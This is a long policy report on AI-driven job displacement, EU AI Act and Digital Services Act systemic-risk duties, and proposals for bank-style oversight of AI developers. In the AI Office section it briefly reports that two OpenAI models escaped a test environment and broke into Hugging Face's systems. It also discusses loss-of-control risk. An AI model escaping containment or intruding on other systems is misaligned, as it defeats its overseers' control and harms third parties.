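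The call centre's own decision also does more damage in the second case. If it alone held back, the total would fall by about 148 months, compared with 2.5 in the first case. If new businesses doubled the number of openings, the total would halve. The call centre can't know either of these things when it buys the software.

### Slow moves and no credit

A new technology can be efficient even if some people lose from it. When software pushes down clerks' wages, employers and customers may gain more than the clerks lose. Economists call an effect that works through prices or wages a pecuniary externality. They usually see it as a reason to compensate the people who lose, if anything, rather than to slow the technology down.

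Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, found an exception. Their argument, with clerks and care workers as the example, runs as follows:

1. Firms need both clerks and care workers, but can automate only the clerks' work.
2. Automation lowers clerks' wages. It raises care workers' wages, because the two kinds of work complement each other.
3. Clerks want to become care workers, but the chance comes up only occasionally. Some of them spend time unemployed or retraining, and all are permanently less productive in the new job than people who started there.
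4. A clerk's income therefore drops sharply and later partly recovers. The clerk would like to borrow against the later income, but can't borrow enough.
5. Extra money now is therefore worth much more to the clerk than the same amount in a few years.
6. Firms compare present and future money using the market interest rate, which reflects the wishes of people who aren't short of cash. They ignore the fact that automation cuts clerks' incomes just when clerks need money most, so they automate too much.

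Suppose a clerk earns $30,000 this year and will earn $54,000 later. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, $100 now is worth as much to the clerk as $180 later. If slightly less automation would give the clerk $100 more this year and $100 less later, the clerk would be better off, but at an interest rate of zero a firm would value the two amounts equally.

Care workers would lose a little from the slower automation. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, the government makes up for this by also slowing clerks' move into care work, which keeps care workers' wages higher. They proved that in almost every version of the model, some combination of the two policies leaves clerks better off and care workers no worse off.

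The result holds only if clerks take time to change jobs and have limited access to credit. If they could change jobs instantly, their incomes would fall once and stay there, and they would have no reason to borrow. If they could borrow freely, they could spread the loss over their careers. The result also requires that the government be unable to pay each displaced worker the right amount at the right time, because such payments would remove the need to slow automation.

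Beraja and Zorzi then fitted a more detailed model to the US economy since 1980. The best policy was a tax on investment in automation that started at about 5%, rose to 7% over a decade and faded to nearly nothing by year 25. With the tax, half of the automation took 22 years to complete instead of 16. Displaced workers gained the equivalent of 0.8% more consumption, but other workers lost 0.19% and later generations lost 0.08%, so the policy did not make everyone better off, although the theory allows for that. The overall gain was 0.2%.

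This benefit is modest and may be smaller for office AI. Beraja and Zorzi note that language AI tends to affect skilled, better-paid people, who can borrow more easily than factory workers or cashiers. But if AI spreads much faster than the automation of the 1980s, more people will be looking for new jobs at the same time.

### Layoffs that cost other firms their customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) examines a different loss. Workers are also customers, so a firm that lays people off reduces its competitors' sales as well as its own.

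Their illustrative example is an industry of seven identical firms, where each job pays $50,000 and AI can do it for $15,000, a saving of $35,000. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their lost pay through new work or benefits. Each automated job therefore costs the industry 0.5 × 0.7 × $50,000 = $17,500 in sales. Because the firms share sales equally, the firm that automated the job loses only $2,500 of that.

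Firms automate the easiest jobs first. The cost of fitting AI into the business rises steadily, from nothing for the first job to $50,000 for the last. A firm acting alone keeps automating until this cost uses up its own gain:

(35,000 − 2,500) / 50,000 = 65% of jobs.

If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales:

(35,000 − 17,500) / 50,000 = 35% of jobs.

Each firm earns about $3,060 more per original job at 35% automation than with no automation, but only about $810 more at 65%. As in the earlier example of 100 firms and a profitable tool, each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do, so foreseeing the problem doesn't help them avoid it. More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would stop at 35%, while firms with a huge number of competitors would go on to 70%.

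The two models make a case for slowing automation on quite different assumptions:

| | Beraja and Zorzi | Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas |
|---|---|---|
| What firms ignore | Displaced workers' need for money now | Sales lost by competitors |
| Does it depend on competition between firms? | No | Yes |
| When the problem disappears | Workers move quickly or can borrow freely | Displaced workers recover all their lost income |
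| Who gains from slowing down | Mainly displaced workers | Workers and owners |

The second result reverses if displaced workers end up in better-paid jobs. They then spend more, and each firm ignores the benefit to its competitors, so firms automate too little and the right policy is a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is less likely, because people who lost their jobs in the past have usually suffered large, lasting losses of earnings.

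Their model has other weaknesses. In its basic version, the industry produces the same amount however many people it employs, so prices fall when spending falls. The lost income counts as a cost, but the lower prices don't count as a benefit to customers. The model also leaves out central banks, which try, imperfectly, to keep total spending steady by cutting interest rates when it falls. If a central bank succeeded, firms would not lose sales overall and the trap would disappear.

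Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their result as a structural vulnerability, not a diagnosis of a current crisis. Falling profits during mass layoffs would be the sign to look for, and they acknowledge that this would take more job displacement than had happened by early 2026.

### What payroll records show

The best-known evidence on AI and jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same firms up to June 2026. It ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up or do.

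Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while employment in less exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms studied rose by about 6%.

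The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. An employer that leaves a vacancy unfilled has no particular person to list as harmed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the difference. This could mean that something other than AI has hurt graduates, or that AI hurts them because it is good at what people learn in college. Employment trends in exposed and unexposed jobs also differed before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic.

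Two other results point more towards AI. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with tasks. AI probably caused part of the gap, but the data can't show how much.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces about their use of AI. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers and customer support staff. The researchers linked the answers to official records up to December 2024 and compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that hadn't, before and after the chatbots arrived. They found no effect on average earnings or hours and could rule out effects larger than 2%.

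Denmark also had a decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use were not responsible for it. This is good evidence against the simple story that firms buy chatbots and stop hiring juniors. But comparing firms can miss a harm common to all of them. If one firm stops hiring juniors because it uses AI, and another because it expects to use AI soon, the comparison shows no difference between them, even though juniors can't get jobs at either. The data also end in 2024, when chatbots could do much less than the AI agents that companies use now.

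Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite newer studies based on administrative records. One, by Tucker, shows similar patterns by age and exposure in US government data. Another, by Hyman and co-authors, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers in California, so job losses may not come only from reduced hiring.

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US calculated a larger figure, 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than there would be if the growth of 2005–2019 had continued. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). Comparing employment with an old trend can't separate these causes.

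### Call centres and the Philippines

Call centres are among the most obvious candidates for automation. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, found in October 2026 that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarters it examined since 2009, only the latest eight had lower employment than a year earlier.

The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs kept pace with other office jobs until ChatGPT came out, then fell behind. A general slump in office work therefore can't explain the difference, but Revelio Labs did not compare call centres that use AI with ones that don't. Of the workers in these countries who moved to other jobs, only 10.8% got better-paid roles in fields such as technical support or software. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs,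 usually for less money.

In the Philippines, contact centres and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. The industry's association says AI is helping (Ayeng, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, 2026), though it has an interest in saying so. The economist J.C. Punongbayan points out in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the total doesn't isolate AI's effect. Companies may have cut some jobs while adding others, and might have hired more people without automation.

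AI could also be causing both the growth in the Philippines and the decline elsewhere. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. If AI helps an agent in Manila serve customers in Ohio, the Philippines may gain jobs that Ohio loses. The Philippine employer would see its business grow, the Ohio employer would get a cheaper supplier, and neither would have a reason to record the change as a risk.

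### What employers and AI developers can do

Employers can give workers more time to find new jobs by announcing layoffs early. In the United States, the federal WARN Act generally requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. If all 30 employers in the call-centre example gave two months' notice, 40 of the 300 agents would find jobs before their pay stopped, and the total time without work would fall by about a quarter, from 2,250 months to 1,690. This is a real improvement and takes employers little effort, but it doesn't help graduates who are never hired.

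Retraining helps most when it leads to jobs that exist. Punongbayan asks "upskill into what?" and suggests judging programmes by whether people find work, keep it and earn more. He also wants employers to offer paid apprenticeships if AI takes over the simple tasks that beginners used to learn on. Employers have some reason to do this because they will need experienced staff later, but a competitor can avoid the cost of training by hiring the apprentices afterwards. Each employer may therefore train too few people, even if they all complain about a shortage.

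Employers could agree to automate more slowly, but in the seven-firm example, any firm would earn more by breaking the agreement. An agreement among competitors to limit cost-cutting might also violate competition law.

Developers can't control their customers' hiring, but they can publish data on how people use their models. Anthropic's Economic Index reports which work tasks people bring to its model Claude, and whether they use it to replace their own effort or add to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this data to distinguish occupations where AI mostly replaces people's effort from those where it mostly adds to it. One developer's users may not be typical, so similar figures from its competitors would help. ADP's payroll records are just as important, because no employer could have found the gap in young people's employment from its own payroll. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries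 dashboard* now summarizes ADP's records for the public.

### Insurance, taxes and demand

A private insurer would struggle to sell cover against the automation of an occupation, because many customers would claim at once. Governments can spread the cost across all taxpayers and over time. Beraja and Zorzi calculated that wage supplements worth about $20,000 would help the average displaced worker as much as their automation tax. Supplements for five million workers would cost $100 billion, which they note is far more than the United States budgets for its existing programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade.

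Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare several policies in their model. With the figures used earlier, the results are:

| Policy | Share of jobs each firm automates | Best share for the firms together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Retraining that raises recovered income from 30% to 60% | 67% | 50% |
| Basic income, or a tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Firms give workers half their profits | 64% | 35% |
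| Five of the seven firms agree to cooperate | 45% for members, 65% for others | 35% |
| Tax of $15,000 per automated job | 35% | 35% |

In the model, a basic income doesn't change the amount of automation because everyone receives it, whether or not they lose their job, though it still helps people pay the rent. Retraining doesn't slow automation either, but it makes more automation worthwhile, which seems better than preserving jobs that software can do.

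Only the tax closes the gap completely, but it would be hard to collect. Tax inspectors would have to decide how many jobs a piece of software had replaced, including jobs that a growing company never created. A national tax could also push the work abroad. Beraja and Zorzi mention two alternatives, compulsory severance pay and higher payroll taxes for firms that lay off more people. Layoffs are easier to measure, but employers could avoid these charges by not replacing people who leave, and both policies would give them another reason not to hire young people.

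A simpler first step would be to stop subsidizing automation. Beraja and Zorzi cite research suggesting that the US tax system favours it over employing people, and note that South Korea has reduced its tax credits for automation.

Governments can also increase the demand for workers. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, argues that full employment should take priority over cash payments, according to Irwin and Brown. He would use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in areas such as care and education. In the call-centre example, raising the number of suitable openings from 20 to 40 a month would halve everyone's wait, which no single employer could achieve. But the new jobs may not suit everyone who is laid off. A programmer, for example, may not want to care for the elderly, or may not have the skills to do it well.

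### Buffers for a change that may last

Mass displacement resembles a fire sale in that many people looking for the same jobs at once wait longer and accept lower pay. If the 30 employers spread their 300 job cuts over 15 months, at 20 a month, almost nobody would wait long, although the same number of jobs would disappear. But an employer that delayed its cuts would have higher costs than its competitors in the meantime.

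Beraja and Zorzi's temporary tax is the closest equivalent to a macroprudential rule, because it slows automation across the whole economy while workers are moving to new jobs, then expires. Unemployment insurance is somewhat like the countercyclical capital buffer, because a government can build up a fund in good years and pay it out in bad ones.

The comparison with bank buffers works less well if the jobs never come back. A bank can use its buffer to get through a recession and then lend as before. A clerk can live on benefits through a recession and return to similar work, but if software has taken over that work, the clerk will still need a new occupation when the benefits run out. Support would then have to cover the move to a new occupation, including training and perhaps a period of lower wages, as well as the time out of work.

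A rule would also need a reliable signal. The gap in young people's employment is an obvious candidate, but its size depends heavily on how researchers account for education. A government that raised an automation tax whenever the gap widened might be responding to a problem that AI didn't cause. Bank regulators also have imperfect indicators, but they can act on them, whereas labour ministries generally have no power to decide how fast employers adopt software.

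### The case for treating it as ordinary change

There is a good argument for leaving this kind of job loss out of a risk framework. New technology has destroyed jobs since the Industrial Revolution, but new kinds of work have largely replaced them, and customers have benefited from cheaper goods. In two June 2026 assessments cited by Punongbayan, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment or unemployment, and the International Labour Organization concluded that large-scale displacement remained limited.

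Beraja and Zorzi's argument also isn't specific to AI. They say it could apply to offshoring, or to any new business that drives out an old one. Few people would want a good restaurant to pay a special tax because the bad one next door had to close. The waiters who lost their jobs need help whatever the cause. If a programme helped only people who lost their jobs to AI, officials would have to establish whether AI caused each job loss, which the payroll studies can't do for the economy as a whole.

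This is a strong argument for helping everyone who loses a job, but a weaker one for assuming that existing help will be enough. New work may arrive too late or go to other people. Forecasts also differ widely. Humlum and Vestergaard contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Ordinary unemployment insurance could easily cope if Acemoglu is right, but probably not if Amodei is.

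Governments can act without choosing between these forecasts. More generous insurance and better training would be useful even if AI had little effect on jobs, and governments could expand both if the effect were large. An automation tax is riskier because it would do harm if most displaced workers moved into better jobs.

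## How EU law assigns systemic risk to single companies

A call centre that replaces its agents with AI generally has no duty to assess the effect on the job market, but under EU law the AI model's developer might. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". (A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task and be built into many products.) The Digital Services Act gives the largest online platforms a similar duty. Under both laws, each company assesses the risks of its own product or service.

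### Two legal definitions

The 2010 regulation that created the European Systemic Risk Board defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the economy and the EU's internal market. Under this definition, no particular firm has to cause the disruption.

Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes in full, ties systemic risk to a product, the general-purpose AI model, and sets three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread on a large scale through the businesses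 that build on the models.

The two definitions give different answers in many cases:

| Danger | Systemic in finance? | Systemic under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model helps a small group make a biological weapon | Only if the attack disrupts the financial system | Yes |
| Banks that own the same assets all sell at once | Yes | No, because no AI model causes it |
| Many banks make the same bad loans on the advice of an older, weaker model | Yes, if the losses are large enough | Probably not |
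| The most capable model goes offline and half a country's banks can't make payments | Yes | Arguable |

It is debatable whether the outage counts as a systemic risk, because such a risk must be "specific" to advanced capabilities. The outage would do just as much damage if the banks all relied on a simpler model, so the risk doesn't seem specific to those capabilities. But the banks may have handed their payments over to the model only because it was so capable.

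IEU Monitoring (2024) describes the AI Act's systemic risks more simply, as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Such harm is closer to societal harm than to structural harm. One company can cause it alone, so it makes sense to ask that company to prevent it.

### Which models count

The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as multiplying two numbers (the European Commission's *Article 51*). Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion adjustable parameters on 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token:

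6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24.

This model is below the threshold. If it were trained on twice as much text, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25, and the presumption would apply. A provider can still try to convince the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk, as EY (2025) points out.

This calculation does not include the number of people or companies using the model. Bank regulators, by comparison, look at a bank's connections and at how hard its services would be to replace. The Commission can, however, designate a model below the threshold, and one criterion is whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. According to the law's explanatory notes, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a model should count as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". A widely used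 model could therefore qualify, but its provider would still look for risks specific to advanced capabilities.

The threshold may soon cover too many models. The experts who drafted the EU's guidance for providers assumed only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these rules, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to use its power to update the threshold. The figure was still 10^25 in the text of July 27, 2026, and that year's package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, had not changed the article that sets it.

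### The four duties and the Code of Practice

Under Article 55, providers of these models must test them, including by trying to provoke unwanted behavior; assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents; and protect the models against theft and other cyberattacks.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into a procedure. Signing is voluntary and providers may comply in other ways, but following the Code creates a presumption that a provider complies with the law (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

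That chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines systemic risk management as coordinated processes and measures "to direct an organisation with regard to systemic risk". This is almost ISO's definition of risk management with one word added. The procedure also resembles ISO's:

1. The provider identifies the systemic risks that come from its model and describes how each could lead to harm.
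2. It tests the model, collects other evidence, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is.
3. It compares the results with criteria that it has set in advance, adding a safety margin.
4. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider restricts or withholds the model, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

Every provider has to include four risks. The model might help people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. It might make large cyberattacks easier. People might lose the ability to direct it or shut it down. The model might also manipulate large populations or important decision-makers.

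A provider also has to compile a wider list of risks that might be systemic, drawing on examples in the Code. The examples include risks to non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, critical infrastructure, economic security and democracy, and risks from concentration of power. The provider then decides which of the listed risks meet the legal definition of systemic risk and need the full analysis.

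The Code is stricter than ISO 31000 or NIST's framework. A provider has to send a report on its model, with almost no redactions, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. For its most capable models, it generally has to update the report every six months. Executives in charge of research or products are responsible for the risks, and a separate executive monitors how they manage them. A provider that finds a risk unacceptable can't continue without addressing it. But the organization that wants to use the model also decides how much risk is acceptable, as with the medical clinics in the earlier example.

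CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code could meaningfully improve AI safety if enough companies adopt it. That seems right for risks such as a model helping someone build biological weapons, because a developer can test for this ability and train the model to refuse. Companies were already working on these risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) found that Meta's most urgent concerns were cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while xAI focused on malicious use and loss of control.

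### How discrimination left the required list

Discrimination was among the required risks in the first two drafts of the Code:

| Version | Risks that every provider had to assess | Other societal risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 14, 2024 | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, **large-scale discrimination** | Homogenization of knowledge, as part of manipulation |
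| Second draft, December 19, 2024 | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of human oversight, manipulation, **large-scale illegal discrimination** | To consider: reliance on a few models, privacy, economic stability |
| Third draft, March 11, 2025 | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, manipulation | Discrimination and privacy become optional |
| Final version, July 2025 | The same four | Examples to draw on, including non-discrimination and economic security |

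In its summary of the first draft, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin noted the homogenization of knowledge, which is related to algorithmic monoculture. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* came closer to describing monoculture itself, asking providers to consider the danger that one failure could affect everyone because of "system-wide reliance on a small number of models". The final list of examples mentions critical infrastructure but has no such wording. The second draft also acknowledged that a provider might be able to assess some risks but not reduce them.

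The digital rights group CDT (2024) complained that even the first draft put discrimination last and treated it narrowly. The third draft made it optional, mainly because the drafters understood the legal definition's phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" to exclude harms that less advanced models could also cause. They also thought that other laws and the AI Act's own rules for particular uses of AI dealt better with discrimination and privacy. Supporters of the change added that it would make compliance easier, because the Code would resemble safety frameworks that many companies already had. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups replied that those frameworks were not adequate for complying with the Act.

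CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) challenged both of the drafters' reasons. CDT cited research that found larger language models understood African-American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. Some discrimination may therefore get worse as capabilities improve, and could meet even a narrow reading of the definition of systemic risk. The law's explanatory notes also mention discriminatory content as an example of such risk.

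CDT's objection to relying on other laws is stronger. Suppose a small company builds a hiring tool on a large developer's model, and the model undervalues women's résumés. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses apply to the hiring tool, but the small company must manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by giving customers technical information. Because the bias comes from the underlying model, the company may be able to do very little about it. The developer could do more, but the third draft allowed it to leave discrimination out.

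The Digital Omnibus later widened the gap. It postponed many of the rules for high-risk uses, including hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). EU discrimination law still applies in the meantime, but the specific AI rules that the drafters wanted to rely on do not.

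The final version partly addresses the criticism. Providers have to draw on the wider examples when they compile their lists, so they must at least consider discrimination, but they can still drop it if they conclude that it isn't specific to advanced capabilities. Hacker and colleagues note that the four required risks hardly mention fundamental rights, except to a limited extent under manipulation.

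### Monoculture, concentration and job loss

These rules would not cover the pymetrics hiring models or RealPage's rent-setting programs, because they are not general-purpose models. The rules become relevant if thousands of employers or banks start using the same leading language model for important decisions.

A provider could then include monoculture in its assessment. The Code lists the number of business users, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance among possible sources of systemic risk. It also lists collusion and failures of coordination between AI systems, which *Regulating AI Agents* describes as especially relevant to agents. The Bank of England is worried about this sort of interaction in financial markets.

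The definition of systemic risk is again the difficulty. Older models can also sort résumés, so a provider could reasonably argue that the risk of the same applicants being rejected everywhere isn't specific to the newest capabilities. Under the Code, a model's reach can contribute to systemic risk, but the risk must still be specific to those capabilities.

A provider may also overlook wide use when it updates its model. The Code allows less outside testing if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on tests of relevant capabilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. But a model that is no more capable can still be more dangerous if ten times as many banks use it. The provider must also check for any other reason to think the risk has increased, and a careful provider would include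 its number of users in that check.

Job loss fits the definition better than monoculture does. If a new model can do accounting work that no earlier model could, the resulting job losses are fairly specific to its capabilities. They could also affect the whole EU market, and the Code mentions economic security. A provider could therefore make a good case for including job loss, though the Code doesn't name it and a provider could probably leave it out.

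Suppose a provider did include it and expected employers to use a new model to cut 200,000 jobs in the EU within a year. The provider could delay the launch or release the model gradually. But if competitors' models could already do 80% of the same work, keeping the new one off the market would save at most 40,000 of those jobs, and only until competitors caught up. The provider could help more by publishing its forecast to give governments time to expand training and benefits.

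To limit concentration, the provider could refuse new customers once, say, 30% of a country's banks used its model. This would reduce the damage from an outage but send business to its rivals. If several providers instead agreed to divide the banks among themselves, they would probably break competition law.

The Code's incident reporting system also fits job loss poorly. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure that involves its model, and ten days to report a death. It later has to explain which of the model's outputs led to the incident. When employers gradually stop hiring junior accountants, the incident has no start date and there is no faulty output to investigate.

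### What happened when platforms assessed themselves

The Digital Services Act has required similar self-assessments since 2023. Its strictest rules, in Articles 33 to 43, apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their providers must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, and before launching a feature that could greatly affect those risks. They must then reduce the risks, pay for an independent audit, give approved researchers access to data, and publish the assessment and audit report with confidential details removed.

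The two laws differ in several ways that affect how well a regulator or researcher can compare companies:

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies | Platforms with 45 million monthly EU users | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| Risks they must assess | Illegal content; fundamental rights; elections and public security; health, minors and well-being | Weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; manipulation |
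| Outside check | Yearly audit | Outside testing, with exceptions |
| What they publish | Assessments and audit reports | Summaries, where necessary |
| Yearly public report comparing companies' risks | Required | Not required |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Because the Digital Services Act lists the systemic risks, including those to non-discrimination, a platform can't exclude any of them from the definition. But it can still choose which to emphasize. According to an initial analysis of the first published assessments, reported by CDT, platforms had concentrated on what users did and paid too little attention to risks from the design of their own services, including their algorithms. Platforms have a financial reason to prefer this approach, since removing users' posts is usually cheaper than redesigning a profitable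 product.

The Commission has enforced the duty to assess risks. In April 2024, it opened proceedings against TikTok for launching an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing whether the rewards could be addictive. TikTok promised to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently, and in August 2024 the Commission made the promise legally binding without ruling on whether TikTok had broken the law.

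In July 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that the online marketplace Temu had assessed the risk from illegal products inaccurately, partly because it had relied on general industry information instead of details about its own marketplace. In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the law, €120 million against X, for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising database and restrictions on researchers' access to data.

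The cases against TikTok and Temu suggest that a duty to assess risks can work when one company's design is the problem. The objection to Temu's assessment is reasonable, but it also encourages companies to focus on themselves. Suppose a teenager spends 45 minutes a day on each of four platforms. Each company may correctly conclude that 45 minutes does little harm, although the teenager spends three hours a day on the platforms in total.

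The law partly addresses this by requiring a board of national regulators to work with the Commission on an annual public report about the most prominent and recurrent risks across platforms. The first came out in November 2025. The report can show that several platforms have the same problem, but adding up the hours one teenager spends on all of them would require data about individual users.

### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

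The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the office can restrict a model's access to the EU market. For a provider with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million.

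The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55 (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models.

The EU still depends heavily on what providers tell it. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post.

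The Office is also short of staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. A year earlier, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the Office's AI safety unit and higher pay to attract experts.

### What all the reports together could reveal

The best argument for making each company assess systemic risk is that a regulator can compare the results. A single provider may not know that its model shares a weakness with a competitor's, or how many banks use each. The AI Office receives reports from every provider that follows the Code, so it could look for patterns across the industry.

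The Office could not determine the combined risk just by adding up the reports. Suppose five providers each estimate that employers could use their model to replace 0.5% of the EU's office jobs next year, and each considers anything below 1% acceptable. The total is 0.5% if all five models can replace the same jobs, but 2.5% if no two models can replace the same jobs. Because the five estimates are identical in both cases, the Office would have to ask each provider which occupations its estimate covers.

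The Code makes this kind of comparison harder by letting providers express their estimates in different ways. One provider can call a risk "moderate", while another gives a range of probabilities and a cost in euros. The reports must describe how customers use a model but need not name the customers. Financial firms' registers under DORA name their suppliers, so financial supervisors may have better information than the AI Office about supplier concentration in banking.

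The Office could learn more by testing the models itself. Suppose it gives three providers' models the same 1,000 loan applications, and each model misjudges 100 of them. If their errors are unrelated, all three will misjudge about one application (1,000 × 0.1^3 = 1). If all three misjudge the same 60, banks gain much less protection from using different suppliers than they might think. In both cases, each provider could accurately report a 10% error rate. Outside researchers can run some of these tests, as Spiro did with forecasts, but they can't demand access to unreleased versions or records of how companies use the models.

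The AI Office shows little sign of doing this yet. The Code doesn't require it to combine the reports, and the Office appears not to have published a comparison by early December 2026. It may be comparing them privately, since the reports contain trade secrets and details that could help attackers. In July 2025, the chairs warned that it was "nobody's job" at the Office to follow frontier AI developments and consider what they meant for its work, and recommended a separate foresight unit.

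If the Office found that two-thirds of the EU's banks relied on the same three models, it could tell the providers. The Code requires them to take relevant information from the Office into account when they compile their lists of risks, so they would have to consider the banks' dependence even though none could have discovered it alone. The Office could also ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict its model if necessary. But the AI Act gives it no power to make some of the banks switch to another model.

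## Proposals to oversee AI developers as banks are overseen

The EU's AI Office receives safety reports from many AI developers, but nothing obliges it to combine them. In July, Mehta (2026) proposed in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that a public body should combine such reports. Mehta compares current AI safety rules to bank regulation before 2008. The AI rules deal with one model or release at a time, and nobody is responsible for watching dangers build up across the industry.

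The proposal covers AI systems that developers use internally for research, testing and production. Developers often run their most capable models internally before releasing them, and few rules apply to this use. A second phase could cover released products.

### One coordinator for many labs

Mehta sees a gap between discovering a danger and acting on it, and proposes to close it by adapting a reporting system that the Federation of American Scientists suggested in 2024. If a lab's testers discovered that a new model could break into the control systems of power stations, they would send a report in a standard format to a government coordinator, who would judge how serious the danger was and pass the report to a working group on cyber threats. The group would already have agreed on steps such as isolating the model, revoking access to it and warning the power companies. Separate groups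 would deal with biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models.

Independent researchers and government testers can also submit reports. Lab staff take turns serving in the working groups but must withdraw when a report concerns their own employer.

Mehta suggests that in the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, could receive the reports and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could evaluate them. Neither can force a lab to report, so the system would begin as a voluntary pilot. Other countries would have their own coordinators and use the same format, much as national bank supervisors each apply the Basel standards.

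### Three metrics for each model

The other half of the proposal sets safety requirements for each model. They depend partly on its "effective compute-at-risk" (ECAR), a rough estimate of how much damage the model could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR = C × A × R.

C is the amount of computation used to train the model. A is its autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system in the industry so far. R is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect, compared with the most widely deployed model. ECAR would distinguish a chatbot from an agent with access to a company's servers, while both can fall on the same side of the EU's main threshold, which is based only on training computation.

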